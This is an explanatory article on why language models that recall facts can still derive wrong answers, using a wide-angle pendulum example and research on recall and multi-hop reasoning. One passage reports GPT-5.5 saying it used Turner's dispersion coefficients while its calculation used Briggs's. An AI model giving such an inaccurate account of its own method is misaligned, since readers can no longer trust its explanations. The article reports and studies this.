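# Why language models that recall facts correctly can still derive wrong conclusions

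## Recalling a fact and deriving a result

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often state facts, such as the value of a physical constant, the statement of a theorem or the year of a treaty. They also solve problems, which takes more than recalling facts. A model can write down the right law with the right constant and still reach a wrong number because the law does not hold in that case, because the problem also needed a second fact, or because it dropped a sign in the algebra. It may then add an explanation that does not support the answer. Even strong models make such errors. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, now solve research-level physics problems, and in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 79 per cent on a set of hard expert-written questions after experts corrected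 the grading.

### What a language model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of five hundred tokens therefore takes about five hundred runs.

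The model is a neural network, a very long calculation made mostly of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. During training, the network predicts each token of a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Whatever a model retains from its training text, including the value of g, is stored in its parameters. It cannot look facts up unless someone connects it to a search engine.

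Each token enters the model as a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the lists and sends them to the next, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and each new token requires one. A standard model has the same number of layers for easy and hard questions, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence in a single pass. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results as tokens, which later passes take as input.

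This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Users first got models to write it by including worked examples in their prompts. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In the method that Jurafsky and Martin describe, developers pose problems whose answers a program can check, reward responses with correct answers, and thereby adjust the model's parameters to make similar responses more likely. If the program checks only the final number, a faulty derivation that happens to reach the correct one earns the same reward as a sound derivation.

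### Facts with conditions attached

Factual recall means producing a fact stored in the model's parameters. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", without needing any intermediate steps. A derivation goes from given premises to a result through a sequence of steps, each meant to follow from earlier ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) similarly describes reasoning as linked steps that follow from one another and end in a sound conclusion.

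The problem arises when a model derives a result from a fact it has recalled. A law of physics, unlike a date, is usually true only under certain conditions, called applicability conditions, and people who quote the law often leave them out. For example, nearly everyone who has taken a physics course learned the pendulum law in the version that holds for small swings.

### A pendulum released from 90 degrees

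A small weight hangs from a light, rigid rod 1 m long. Someone holds the rod out horizontally, 90 degrees from its resting position, and lets go. The acceleration due to gravity is 9.81 m/s², and friction is negligible. How long does one full swing take, there and back?

A hypothetical solver recalls that the period of a pendulum of length L is

T = 2π√(L/g)

and puts in the numbers. The square root of 1/9.81 is 0.3193, and 2π times that is 2.006 seconds. The constant is right, the formula matches the textbook, and the arithmetic is correct. The true period is 2.368 seconds.

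The formula rests on an approximation. When the rod makes an angle θ with the vertical, gravity pulls the weight back with a strength proportional to sin θ, and the equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

This equation has no solution in elementary functions, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. The pull is then proportional to the angle, which makes wide and narrow swings take equally long. At 7 degrees the replacement is harmless because θ is 0.1222 and sin θ is 0.1219. At 90 degrees θ is 1.571 and sin θ is 1, so the approximation makes the pull at the moment of release 57 per cent too strong. The excess pull brings the weight back too soon, so the formula gives too short a period.

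Lima and Arun (2006), in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, set out the exact calculation, which starts from the conservation of energy. By the time a weight released at θ₀ has come down to θ, it has dropped by L(cos θ − cos θ₀), and the lost height has turned into speed:

(dθ/dt)² = (2g/L)(cos θ − cos θ₀).

The speed at each angle fixes the time the weight spends on each small piece of the arc. Adding up the pieces from the point of release to the bottom gives a quarter of the period. After a change of variable the whole period is

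T = 4√(L/g) · K(k), with k = sin(θ₀/2),

where K is a standard function, the complete elliptic integral of the first kind:

K(k) = ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin² φ), taken from φ = 0 to π/2.

The exact period is the textbook value times (2/π)K(k). As the swing approaches zero, k approaches 0 and K approaches π/2, so the formula reduces to the textbook law. Here k = sin 45° = 0.7071 and K = 1.854, which gives a factor of 1.180. The exact period is therefore 2.006 × 1.180 = 2.368 seconds, and the solver's answer is 15.3 per cent too low.

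The largest swing for which the textbook law works depends on the accuracy required. According to Lima and Arun, the law is off by more than 0.1 per cent above 7 degrees and by more than 0.5 per cent above 16 degrees. Bernoulli's correction of 1749, which multiplies the textbook value by 1 + θ₀²/16, works for larger swings but also has a limit. For the 90-degree release it gives 2.315 seconds, which is still 2 per cent too short. Lima and Arun also used a laser and a light sensor to time a pendulum made from a 400-gram lead weight and 1.5 m of cotton thread. The measured periods were close to the exact curve for amplitudes up to 90 degrees.

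Suppose someone asks the solver why the calculation didn't use the 90 degrees, and the solver replies that amplitude, the greatest angle of the swing, never affects a pendulum's period. The reply sounds plausible because small swings do take almost exactly the same time whatever their size, but Lima and Arun note that this property disappears as the amplitude grows. The reply repeats the small-swing law and omits the same condition, so it doesn't independently support the answer.

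### A valid argument from a false premise

Logicians have words for what went wrong. In the definitions of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its premises could not all be true and its conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. If all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices; the argument is perfectly valid, and useless. The solver's argument has the same defect in a less visible form:

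1. Every simple pendulum has the period 2π√(L/g).
2. This is a simple pendulum, with L = 1 m and g = 9.81 m/s².
3. Therefore its period is 2.006 s.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, so the argument is valid, but it is unsound because line 1 is false. Every simple pendulum *swinging through a small angle* has very nearly that period, and line 1 leaves out the small-angle condition. Restoring the condition means the conclusion follows only with a further premise, that this pendulum swings through a small angle. That premise is false, so adding it still leaves the argument unsound.

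A checker who only asks whether each line follows from the ones above will therefore find no mistake. Checking the final answer can also fail, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If the release angle is 5 degrees, the same three lines give 2.006 seconds, and any examiner would accept this because the exact value is 2.007. A solver who never looks at the angle would therefore get full marks on a test with only small swings.

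### The steps of a derivation

Done properly, the pendulum problem takes six steps, and many quantitative derivations divide in a similar way.

| Step | In the pendulum problem |
|---|---|
| Recall the law | Produce T = 2π√(L/g) and, if the question omits it, the value of g |
| Check that it applies | Notice that 90 degrees is not a small angle |
| Combine it with other facts | Bring in conservation of energy and the geometry of the arc |
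| Carry out the algebra | Get from the energy equation to K(k) and evaluate it |
| Report the quantity asked for | Give the full period, 2.368 s, and not the 1.184 s between passes through the bottom |
| Justify the result | Give reasons that are true and that lead to 2.368 s |

Language models have made errors at each of these steps, and one set of experiments includes examples of nearly all of them. For *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 436 problems from atmospheric science textbooks and had models answer by writing a short program, which a computer then ran. The program shows which formula the model used, even if the accompanying text describes a different one. The strongest of sixteen model configurations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, scored 97.6 per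 cent, and the weakest scored 41.1 per cent.

To test how much performance depended on recall, the researchers removed the constants or formulas given in 169 problems. The score of GPT-5.5, run without reasoning, fell by 1.8 percentage points, while that of the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B fell by 18.5. The stronger model therefore seldom had trouble recalling what it needed.

The closest parallel to the pendulum is a problem that tests whether a model checks that a law applies. Two balls slide straight at each other on a frictionless plane, the Earth's rotation deflects each a little to one side, and the task is to find the speed at which they just miss. The usual solution assumes that the deflection is slight and that the balls pass at the midpoint. It gives v = fS²/4d, where S is the starting distance between their centres, d is their diameter and f is a measure of the Earth's rotation at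 that latitude. Ran and colleagues made the balls 4 cm wide and set their centres 8 cm apart. At that range the assumption fails, and the exact answer is v = f(S² − d²)/4d. The usual formula gives a speed a third too high, yet in 18 of 27 runs, configurations that had solved the unaltered problem gave exactly that speed. This was the clearest failure among 67 such traps. Across the full set, counting only traps whose original version the model could solve, the failure rate fell from 36 per cent for the weakest configuration to 3 per cent for the strongest.

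Models can fail to combine facts correctly even in a very short problem. In one example, air flows into a cyclone at 3 m/s through the side of a cylinder of radius 500 km and height 1 km and leaves through the top, and the solver must find how fast it rises. The solution requires conservation of mass and the areas of the side, 2πRh, and the top, πR², which give 0.012 m/s. Eleven of the sixteen configurations answered 0.006 m/s in at least some runs because they applied the right principle but lost the factor of two from the geometry. For questions that chain one stored fact to another, researchers measure this kind of failure as the compositionality gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose component facts it answers correctly.

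Algebra errors affect final answers in different ways. In a problem on how the density of saturated water vapour falls with height, 21 of 48 runs differentiated the exponential part of a formula but neglected the factor 1/T in front of it, and their answers were all about 5.5 per cent too low. In a longer problem, on the humidity inside a rising cloud, only four configurations were reliably correct, and the wrong answers ranged over about forty orders of magnitude. Different runs made errors at different steps, and each error affected every later step, so it is very hard to tell from the final answer which step failed.

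A model can also calculate correctly but answer with the wrong quantity. In one trap, the correct answer was the speed of an expanding column of air as seen from outside the rotating Earth, which is 1.823 m/s. Four of 27 runs gave −5.469 m/s, which is the correct speed relative to the ground.

The justification can be wrong independently of the rest of the answer. A problem on smoke spreading from a chimney told the model to use Turner's dispersion coefficients. GPT-5.5 with reasoning reported using them, but its calculation used Briggs's coefficients instead. Ran and colleagues left this problem out of their statistics on the limits of the strongest models because several published formulas fit Turner's charts, so a mismatch in the final number may not be a physics error. The stated method still differed from the one used, and a reader who saw only the explanation could not have detected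 the difference.

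## How a model recalls a law or a constant

Researchers have partly traced how recall works inside the forward pass. They usually study short sentences with the last word missing, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which has a subject (Beats Music), a relation (ownership) and a missing attribute (Apple). "The SI unit of force is the" has the same form.

### From the subject's name to the answer

Each layer of a standard model has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and it is the only part that moves information between positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Both parts add their output to the list, so the list for token *i* after layer *n* is

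x(i, n) = x(i, n−1) + a(i, n) + m(i, n),

where *a* comes from attention and *m* from the MLP. A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the last token of the subject's name is the first position with access to the whole name.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) showed the importance of that position in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every intermediate value as it predicted "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the numbers representing the subject, which usually kept the model from predicting the correct answer. With the noise still in place, they restored one recorded value at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points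 on average. Restoring a single value, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers work like a lookup table, with the subject as the key and its stored properties as the entry. They tested this by changing the parameters of a single MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of such edits, the method produced the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

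Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of events. They took about 1,200 sentences that GPT-2 completed correctly, and as many for the larger GPT-J, and disabled parts of the calculation to see what the answer depended on. Their account has three steps:

1. **The subject's last token gathers properties.** When the researchers converted GPT-2's numbers for "Iron Man" into words, the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject were related to it. Disabling the early MLPs cut that share by about 88 per cent, while disabling attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.
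2. **The relation reaches the last position.** Words such as "is owned by" pass their information to the end of the sentence, where the model will predict the next word. Blocking this transfer lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35 to 45 per cent.
3. **Attention extracts the attribute.** In the upper layers, attention at the last position draws the requested property from the enriched subject. Blocking it from the subject lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent. The right word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own list, and attention moved it to first place.

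The researchers found that attention ranked the right word first in 68 per cent of GPT-2's answers, so the account does not cover every case. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises later work in which several mechanisms each add to the correct answer's score.

### Corrections to the lookup table

The broad sequence has held up better than the idea that each fact is stored in a particular place. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiments on 17 models. GPT and Llama models followed the earlier pattern, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did. The four models they present in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

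Editing facts is also weak evidence of where a model stores them. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the best layers for changing a fact often differ from those where tracing locates it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a different family of models, though in only one of the two it tested. The correlation between a layer's importance for recall and how well editing it worked was 0.33 in that model and 0.98 in the other.

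In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers a model needs to recall a fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's name and fed the others values from a sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the layers with the Gates values were unnecessary for recalling that fact. They ran this search on 2,000 facts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

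The model had usually retrieved the attribute early, after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the older account. But it nearly always needed several layers to do so, and in 79 per cent of Qwen's cases and 33 per cent of Llama's, it could skip some of the layers in between. For about four facts in five, a different and deeper set of layers could also produce the attribute. Hochman and colleagues therefore call the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". It is unclear whether models normally use the deeper set or do so only when someone disrupts the main one.

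These experiments trace facts whose answer is a single word or the beginning of one. A formula such as T = 2π√(L/g) is many tokens long, and the experiments don't show how a model assembles a formula or whether it recalls the conditions under which the formula holds along with it.

### Stored facts that a model cannot reach

A model can store a fact in its parameters and still fail to recall it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* by training small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what each model had read. They then taught each model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. When the training text contained one biography per person, the model answered 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. When it contained five biographies per person, with different wording and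 shuffled sentences, the model answered 96.6 per cent correctly. The facts were the same, but the varied wording tied them more closely to the person's name.

Because commercial models don't come with a list of their training data, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which nearly all developers train on. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out if a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the original passage, cut off just before the name, and had it either continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model, without thinking first, was right more than half the time on either task.

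They counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage. Two asked for the place where Oasis first played, in different words, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model had to get each of the four right more than half the time. The researchers ran these questions with and without thinking, their term for a chain of thought before the answer, and sorted the facts into five profiles:

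| Profile | Stored? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly, and 11 to 12 per cent even with thinking. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success but doesn't count as known after one failed question. For example, a model that correctly answers where Oasis first played but not who first played at the Boardwalk doesn't count as knowing the fact. Some of the gap remains on easier questions that follow the order of the Wikipedia text, where GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of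 the facts it had stored.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most visited. Among stored facts, however, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. Between the 1-billion and the 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 per cent of facts, while recall failures grew to 33 per cent even with thinking.

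### Why writing first helps recall

A chain of thought helps even with a question like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", though it isn't obvious why, since there is nothing to work out. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions. It answered 45.2 per cent correctly when they forced it to skip its reasoning, and 60.1 per cent with its usual reasoning. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised this to 61.2 per cent.

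Ma and Hewitt's explanation is that writing about related ideas can help a model recall a fact. For example, a model may produce "Canberra" more easily after writing about Australia's large cities and purpose-built capitals. They suspected that reasoning models were not very good at this because developers train them mainly on mathematics and code. In support, they found that the extra prompt slightly raised scores on factual questions in all four models they tested, but lowered mathematics scores in three and raised them only in GPT-5.2. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and its score rose from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. It also improved on question sets it had not been trained on.

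The trained model's reasoning didn't look much better, though. It was a little longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and the right answer often appeared earlier. So text can help a model recall something without being an argument for it.

In the first experiment of *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent with this filler. The filler carried no information, but each extra token gave the model another forward pass. Adding more filler stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens, and no amount of it matched the accuracy of real reasoning.

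The rest of the benefit of reasoning came from recalling related facts. Without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer from the list and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

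A model can also recall facts incorrectly while reasoning. On the hard questions, answers were correct 41.4 per cent of the time when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Harder questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. A formula misremembered early in a derivation can therefore introduce an error into the calculation and also make it harder for the model to recall other facts correctly.

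### Using a fact without writing it down

A model may recall a fact perfectly when asked and still be unable to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the use of stored facts, which they call knowledge manipulation, on models that could state nearly everyone's birth date and university subject. They asked the models to classify an attribute, such as whether Anya was born in an even month, and to compare two people. For the comparisons, they gave each of the 100 university subjects an invented "luckiness" score and asked whose subject was luckier, or by how much.

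The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about 50,000 people after training on questions about another 50,000. In the last column, the model wrote down the month or subject before answering.

| Task | Baseline | Answering at once | Writing the attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose subject is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
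| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The even-month result looks good only because the model had so much training. The task requires sorting just twelve months into two groups, yet with 10,000 people in the training set the model was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Practice in writing the attribute first also did not teach the model to answer without writing it. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy on luckiness stayed near chance.

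The difficulty arises with facts that the model must recall from its parameters. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing out the sum. But when it had to compare the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 without writing down the dates, it was right only 52.3 per cent of the time. The pendulum problem may require a similar comparison, because a solver has to recall that the textbook law needs a small angle and then judge whether 90 degrees is small. If the results carry over from birthdays to physics, a model is more likely to make that check when it first writes the condition down. A model has further difficulty when it must chain one stored fact to another without writing down the first.

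Models were even worse at inverting a fact. After training on "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", they could almost never name the person born on that date, even when the question included her birthplace, university, subject and employer. Writing out intermediate steps didn't solve this problem. Accuracy improved only when some of the training text put the attributes before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that these models cannot search their knowledge in reverse.

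Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that conclusion is too strong for recent models. GPT-5 directly recalled 74 per cent of its stored facts on reverse questions, compared with 82.9 per cent in the original direction, and thinking cut the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, reverse versions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise the right answer to a reverse question but had more trouble producing it. These results don't cleanly refute the conclusion, because the web may well contain many of these facts in both orders, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li controlled every sentence their models were trained on.

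### Supplying the facts in the prompt

One way to find out why a model fails a science problem is to give it the facts and see if it still fails. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents two tools for this, first released in August 2025. SciREAS combines 15,567 questions from ten existing science benchmarks. KRUX adds relevant facts to the prompt.

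To get the facts, Li and colleagues had a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, work through each question. They then extracted the general statements from its reasoning and left out anything specific to the question. In one example from their slides, the question is why an AC motor on a variable-frequency supply also needs a variable voltage. One extracted fact is that induction motors work best at a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. It doesn't include the answer, which is that varying the voltage avoids magnetic saturation. A manual check of 300 reasoning traces found no leaked answers.

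The experiment used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of each that the researchers had trained on worked reasoning in mathematics and science. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | Without R1's facts | With R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, trained to reason | 40.8% | 54.5% |
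| Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained to reason | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Putting the relevant facts in the prompt helped the original models more than training did. Many wrong answers that might have looked like poor reasoning disappeared once the models had those facts. Reasoning still mattered, because the trained models gained about as much from the facts as the original ones and stayed ahead of them.

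Li and colleagues offer two possible explanations for these gains. The models may never have learned the facts, or they may have stored them but failed to recall them. To tell these apart, the researchers used versions of the models trained only on mathematical reasoning. They collected the facts that these versions mentioned while solving science questions, then quizzed the original models on them. The original Qwen answered 72.3 per cent of the quiz on GPQA facts correctly, and its mathematics-trained version answered 73.0 per cent, so the training had added little knowledge. Yet the original Qwen scored 63.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, when its prompt included the facts from the mathematics-trained version, compared with 59.0 per cent when it included facts from its own reasoning. Qwen already had most of the useful facts but had failed to recall them when it needed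 them.

Supplying the relevant facts doesn't fully separate recall from reasoning, because it also shows the solver which facts are relevant, and deciding that is often the hard part of a derivation. Someone who reads "a pendulum's period grows with its amplitude" just above the 90-degree problem gets both a fact and a strong hint about how to use it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the supplied facts may make a problem easier even for a model that could already recall them.

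Some failures do come from reasoning. Li and colleagues collected 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with a small reasoning budget and right with a large one. Longer reasoning also helps recall, so this pattern alone doesn't show whether reasoning or recall failed. But human reviewers who examined a sample of the wrong answers attributed 90 per cent of them to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

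GPT-5.5 seldom had trouble recalling what it needed for the textbook problems of Ran and colleagues, but the findings on rare facts suggest that models are more likely to have trouble with less familiar material, such as the exact correction to a well-known law. A model that has stored both may easily recall the law but fail to recall the correction.

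## Combining two known facts without writing the steps

Suppose a question asks for the acceleration due to gravity on the planet that Phobos orbits. Answering it requires knowing that Phobos orbits Mars and that gravity on Mars is 3.71 m/s². Researchers call each lookup a hop, and they call Mars the bridge entity because it links the two hops without being named in the question. A model that first writes "Phobos orbits Mars" only has to recall one fact at a time. If the model has to give the number at once, it must combine both facts inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. Models often fail at this even when they can state both facts.

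### The compositionality gap

To measure the problem, experimenters ask a model three questions, one for each hop and one that combines them. They then look only at the cases where the model got both hops right:

gap = 1 − (number with both hops and the combined question right) / (number with both hops right)

Leaving out the other cases separates failures to combine facts from failures to recall them.

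In an experiment with 20 two-hop chains in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered every first-hop and second-hop question correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, a compositionality gap of 40 per cent. When the combined questions were reworded, it got 14 right, a gap of 30 per cent. Its typical mistake, which two other small models also made, was to give the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

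Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic knowledge (Khandelwal and Pavlick, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, 2025). Larger models did better on single facts and on combinations. But accuracy on single facts rose faster, so the gap did not shrink with size (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024).

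A test of latent reasoning has to stop the model from writing its reasoning down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, uses specially written prompts and restricts the form of the answer. Some commercial models don't let users switch reasoning off, which makes their scores less certain.

### Two lookups in one forward pass

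Retrieving one fact usually takes several layers. A two-hop question requires two retrievals, and the second can't start until the first has produced the bridge entity.

Yang and colleagues looked for both retrievals in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity in this prompt is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they swapped in a different song, such as "Thriller", and compared how strongly the model's internal values pointed to Stevie Wonder. In the best layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the signal was stronger for the right song 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figure was 78 per cent.

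For the second hop, the researchers adjusted the model's internal values to strengthen the Stevie Wonder signal and checked whether its predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did 64 per cent of the time in the smallest model and 61 per cent in the largest. So the larger model was better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it, which may be why Press and colleagues saw no improvement in the gap. The second-hop figure varied widely between kinds of question, and was above 80 per cent at every model size for questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem.

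Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, worked out where in the network each hop takes place. Their prompts included "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads through a bridge entity, John Lennon, to the answer, Yoko Ono. They took the internal values at a given token and layer and inserted them into a different prompt that made the model describe the entity those values represented. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 of 32 on average, at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine". The final answer first appeared around layer 14, at the last token of the prompt. The method is approximate, and it detected the bridge entity in only 46 per cent of these cases.

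Biran and colleagues then looked at questions that LLaMA 3 8B got wrong even though it could answer both hops separately. On these, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 12. A standard model runs its layers once, in order. If it identifies John Lennon in layer 12 but the layers that could supply his wife's name come earlier, it can't return to them.

To test this explanation, the researchers recorded the values from a later layer, inserted them at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the calculation continue from there. This "back-patching" produced the correct answer for 39 per cent of LLaMA 3 8B's failures when applied at the end of the first-hop phrase, and for 47 per cent when applied at the last token. Across six models, the figures ranged from 32 to 66 per cent. The researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, so these figures are upper limits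 on what the technique could achieve in practice. Still, the results suggest that in many cases the model had the fact it needed but reached the bridge entity too late to use that fact.

### Why the later layers can't find the second fact

Commercial models are hard to study further because nobody outside the company knows which facts appeared together in the training text. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained their own 8-layer model on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in all. The training data contained each fact individually and many two-hop chains, equivalent to "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They kept 5 per cent of the facts out of the chains, so the model saw those only individually.

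After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly, but it could answer at most 9 per cent of new two-hop questions. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after about 50 times as many steps it could answer nearly all new questions that combined facts it had seen in chains. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking. The model still scored zero after 2 million steps on questions that combined facts it had seen only on their own.

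The proposed explanation for the jump is how much the model has to store. One version of the experiment had 273,600 training chains, 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts that could appear in chains. Memorising these chains and the 40,000 single facts means storing 313,600 items. A model that works the chains out needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training includes a penalty on large parameter values, which slowly pushes the model towards the solution that stores fewer items.

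The need for two copies also explains the failure. Wang and colleagues traced the calculation and found that the layers up to the fifth retrieve the first fact, while the layers above retrieve the second. A fact used in both roles therefore has to be stored in both places. If a fact never appears as a second hop in training, the model doesn't learn to store a copy in the upper layers, so it can't retrieve the fact there when a new question requires it as the second hop.

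Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used almost the same setup to test the two hops separately. Their 8-layer model learned every individual fact. It could answer new questions when the first fact had appeared only on its own in training, as long as the second had appeared in chains. But when the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained the model.

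Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the bridge entity itself was the problem. Different facts can lead to the same entity, as "Barack's wife" and "the author of *Becoming*" both lead to Michelle Obama. They took the layer-5 values for an entity the model had reached through one fact and inserted them into a two-hop question that reached it through another. Early in training, this swap usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later the model still answered correctly after the swap, first when the inserted values came from facts that had appeared in chains and then also when they came from facts that hadn't. Each improvement came at about the time the model began to answer new questions starting from that kind of fact. Inserting random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using these values. By the end of training, it was finding the bridge entity and representing it consistently.

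Zhang and colleagues then tested the upper layers by trying to predict the values in the final layer from those in layer 5 with a linear map, which can only multiply the values by fixed weights and add them up. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts but clearly worse for two-hop questions. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. For a two-hop question, the upper layers must also look up a new fact about the bridge entity. In this model, they had learned to do so only for facts that had served as second hops in training.

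To fix this, Zhang and colleagues made the bottom four and top four layers share one set of parameters, so the model runs the same four layers twice, feeding the output of the first run into the second. In this looped architecture, the second run can look up anything the first can. The table gives accuracy on new two-hop questions for the GPT-style models, first in the invented world and then on natural-language questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

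| Facts seen only on their own in training | Standard model | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Reliable | 100% | 100% |
| First only | Reliable | 97% | 98% |
| Second only | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Both | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

A looped model based on the newer Llama design improved less, scoring 54 per cent on invented facts and 62 per cent on Wikidata when neither fact had appeared in a chain during training. The internal values changed as expected. In the standard model, the similarity between the bridge entity's values at layer 5 and its values at layer 1 as an ordinary input was about 0, where 1 is a perfect match. In the looped model it was 0.81. Zhang and colleagues also kept the standard design and gave the upper layers extra practice on the missing single facts, presented as internal values rather than tokens. This also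 helped substantially but required an extra stage of training.

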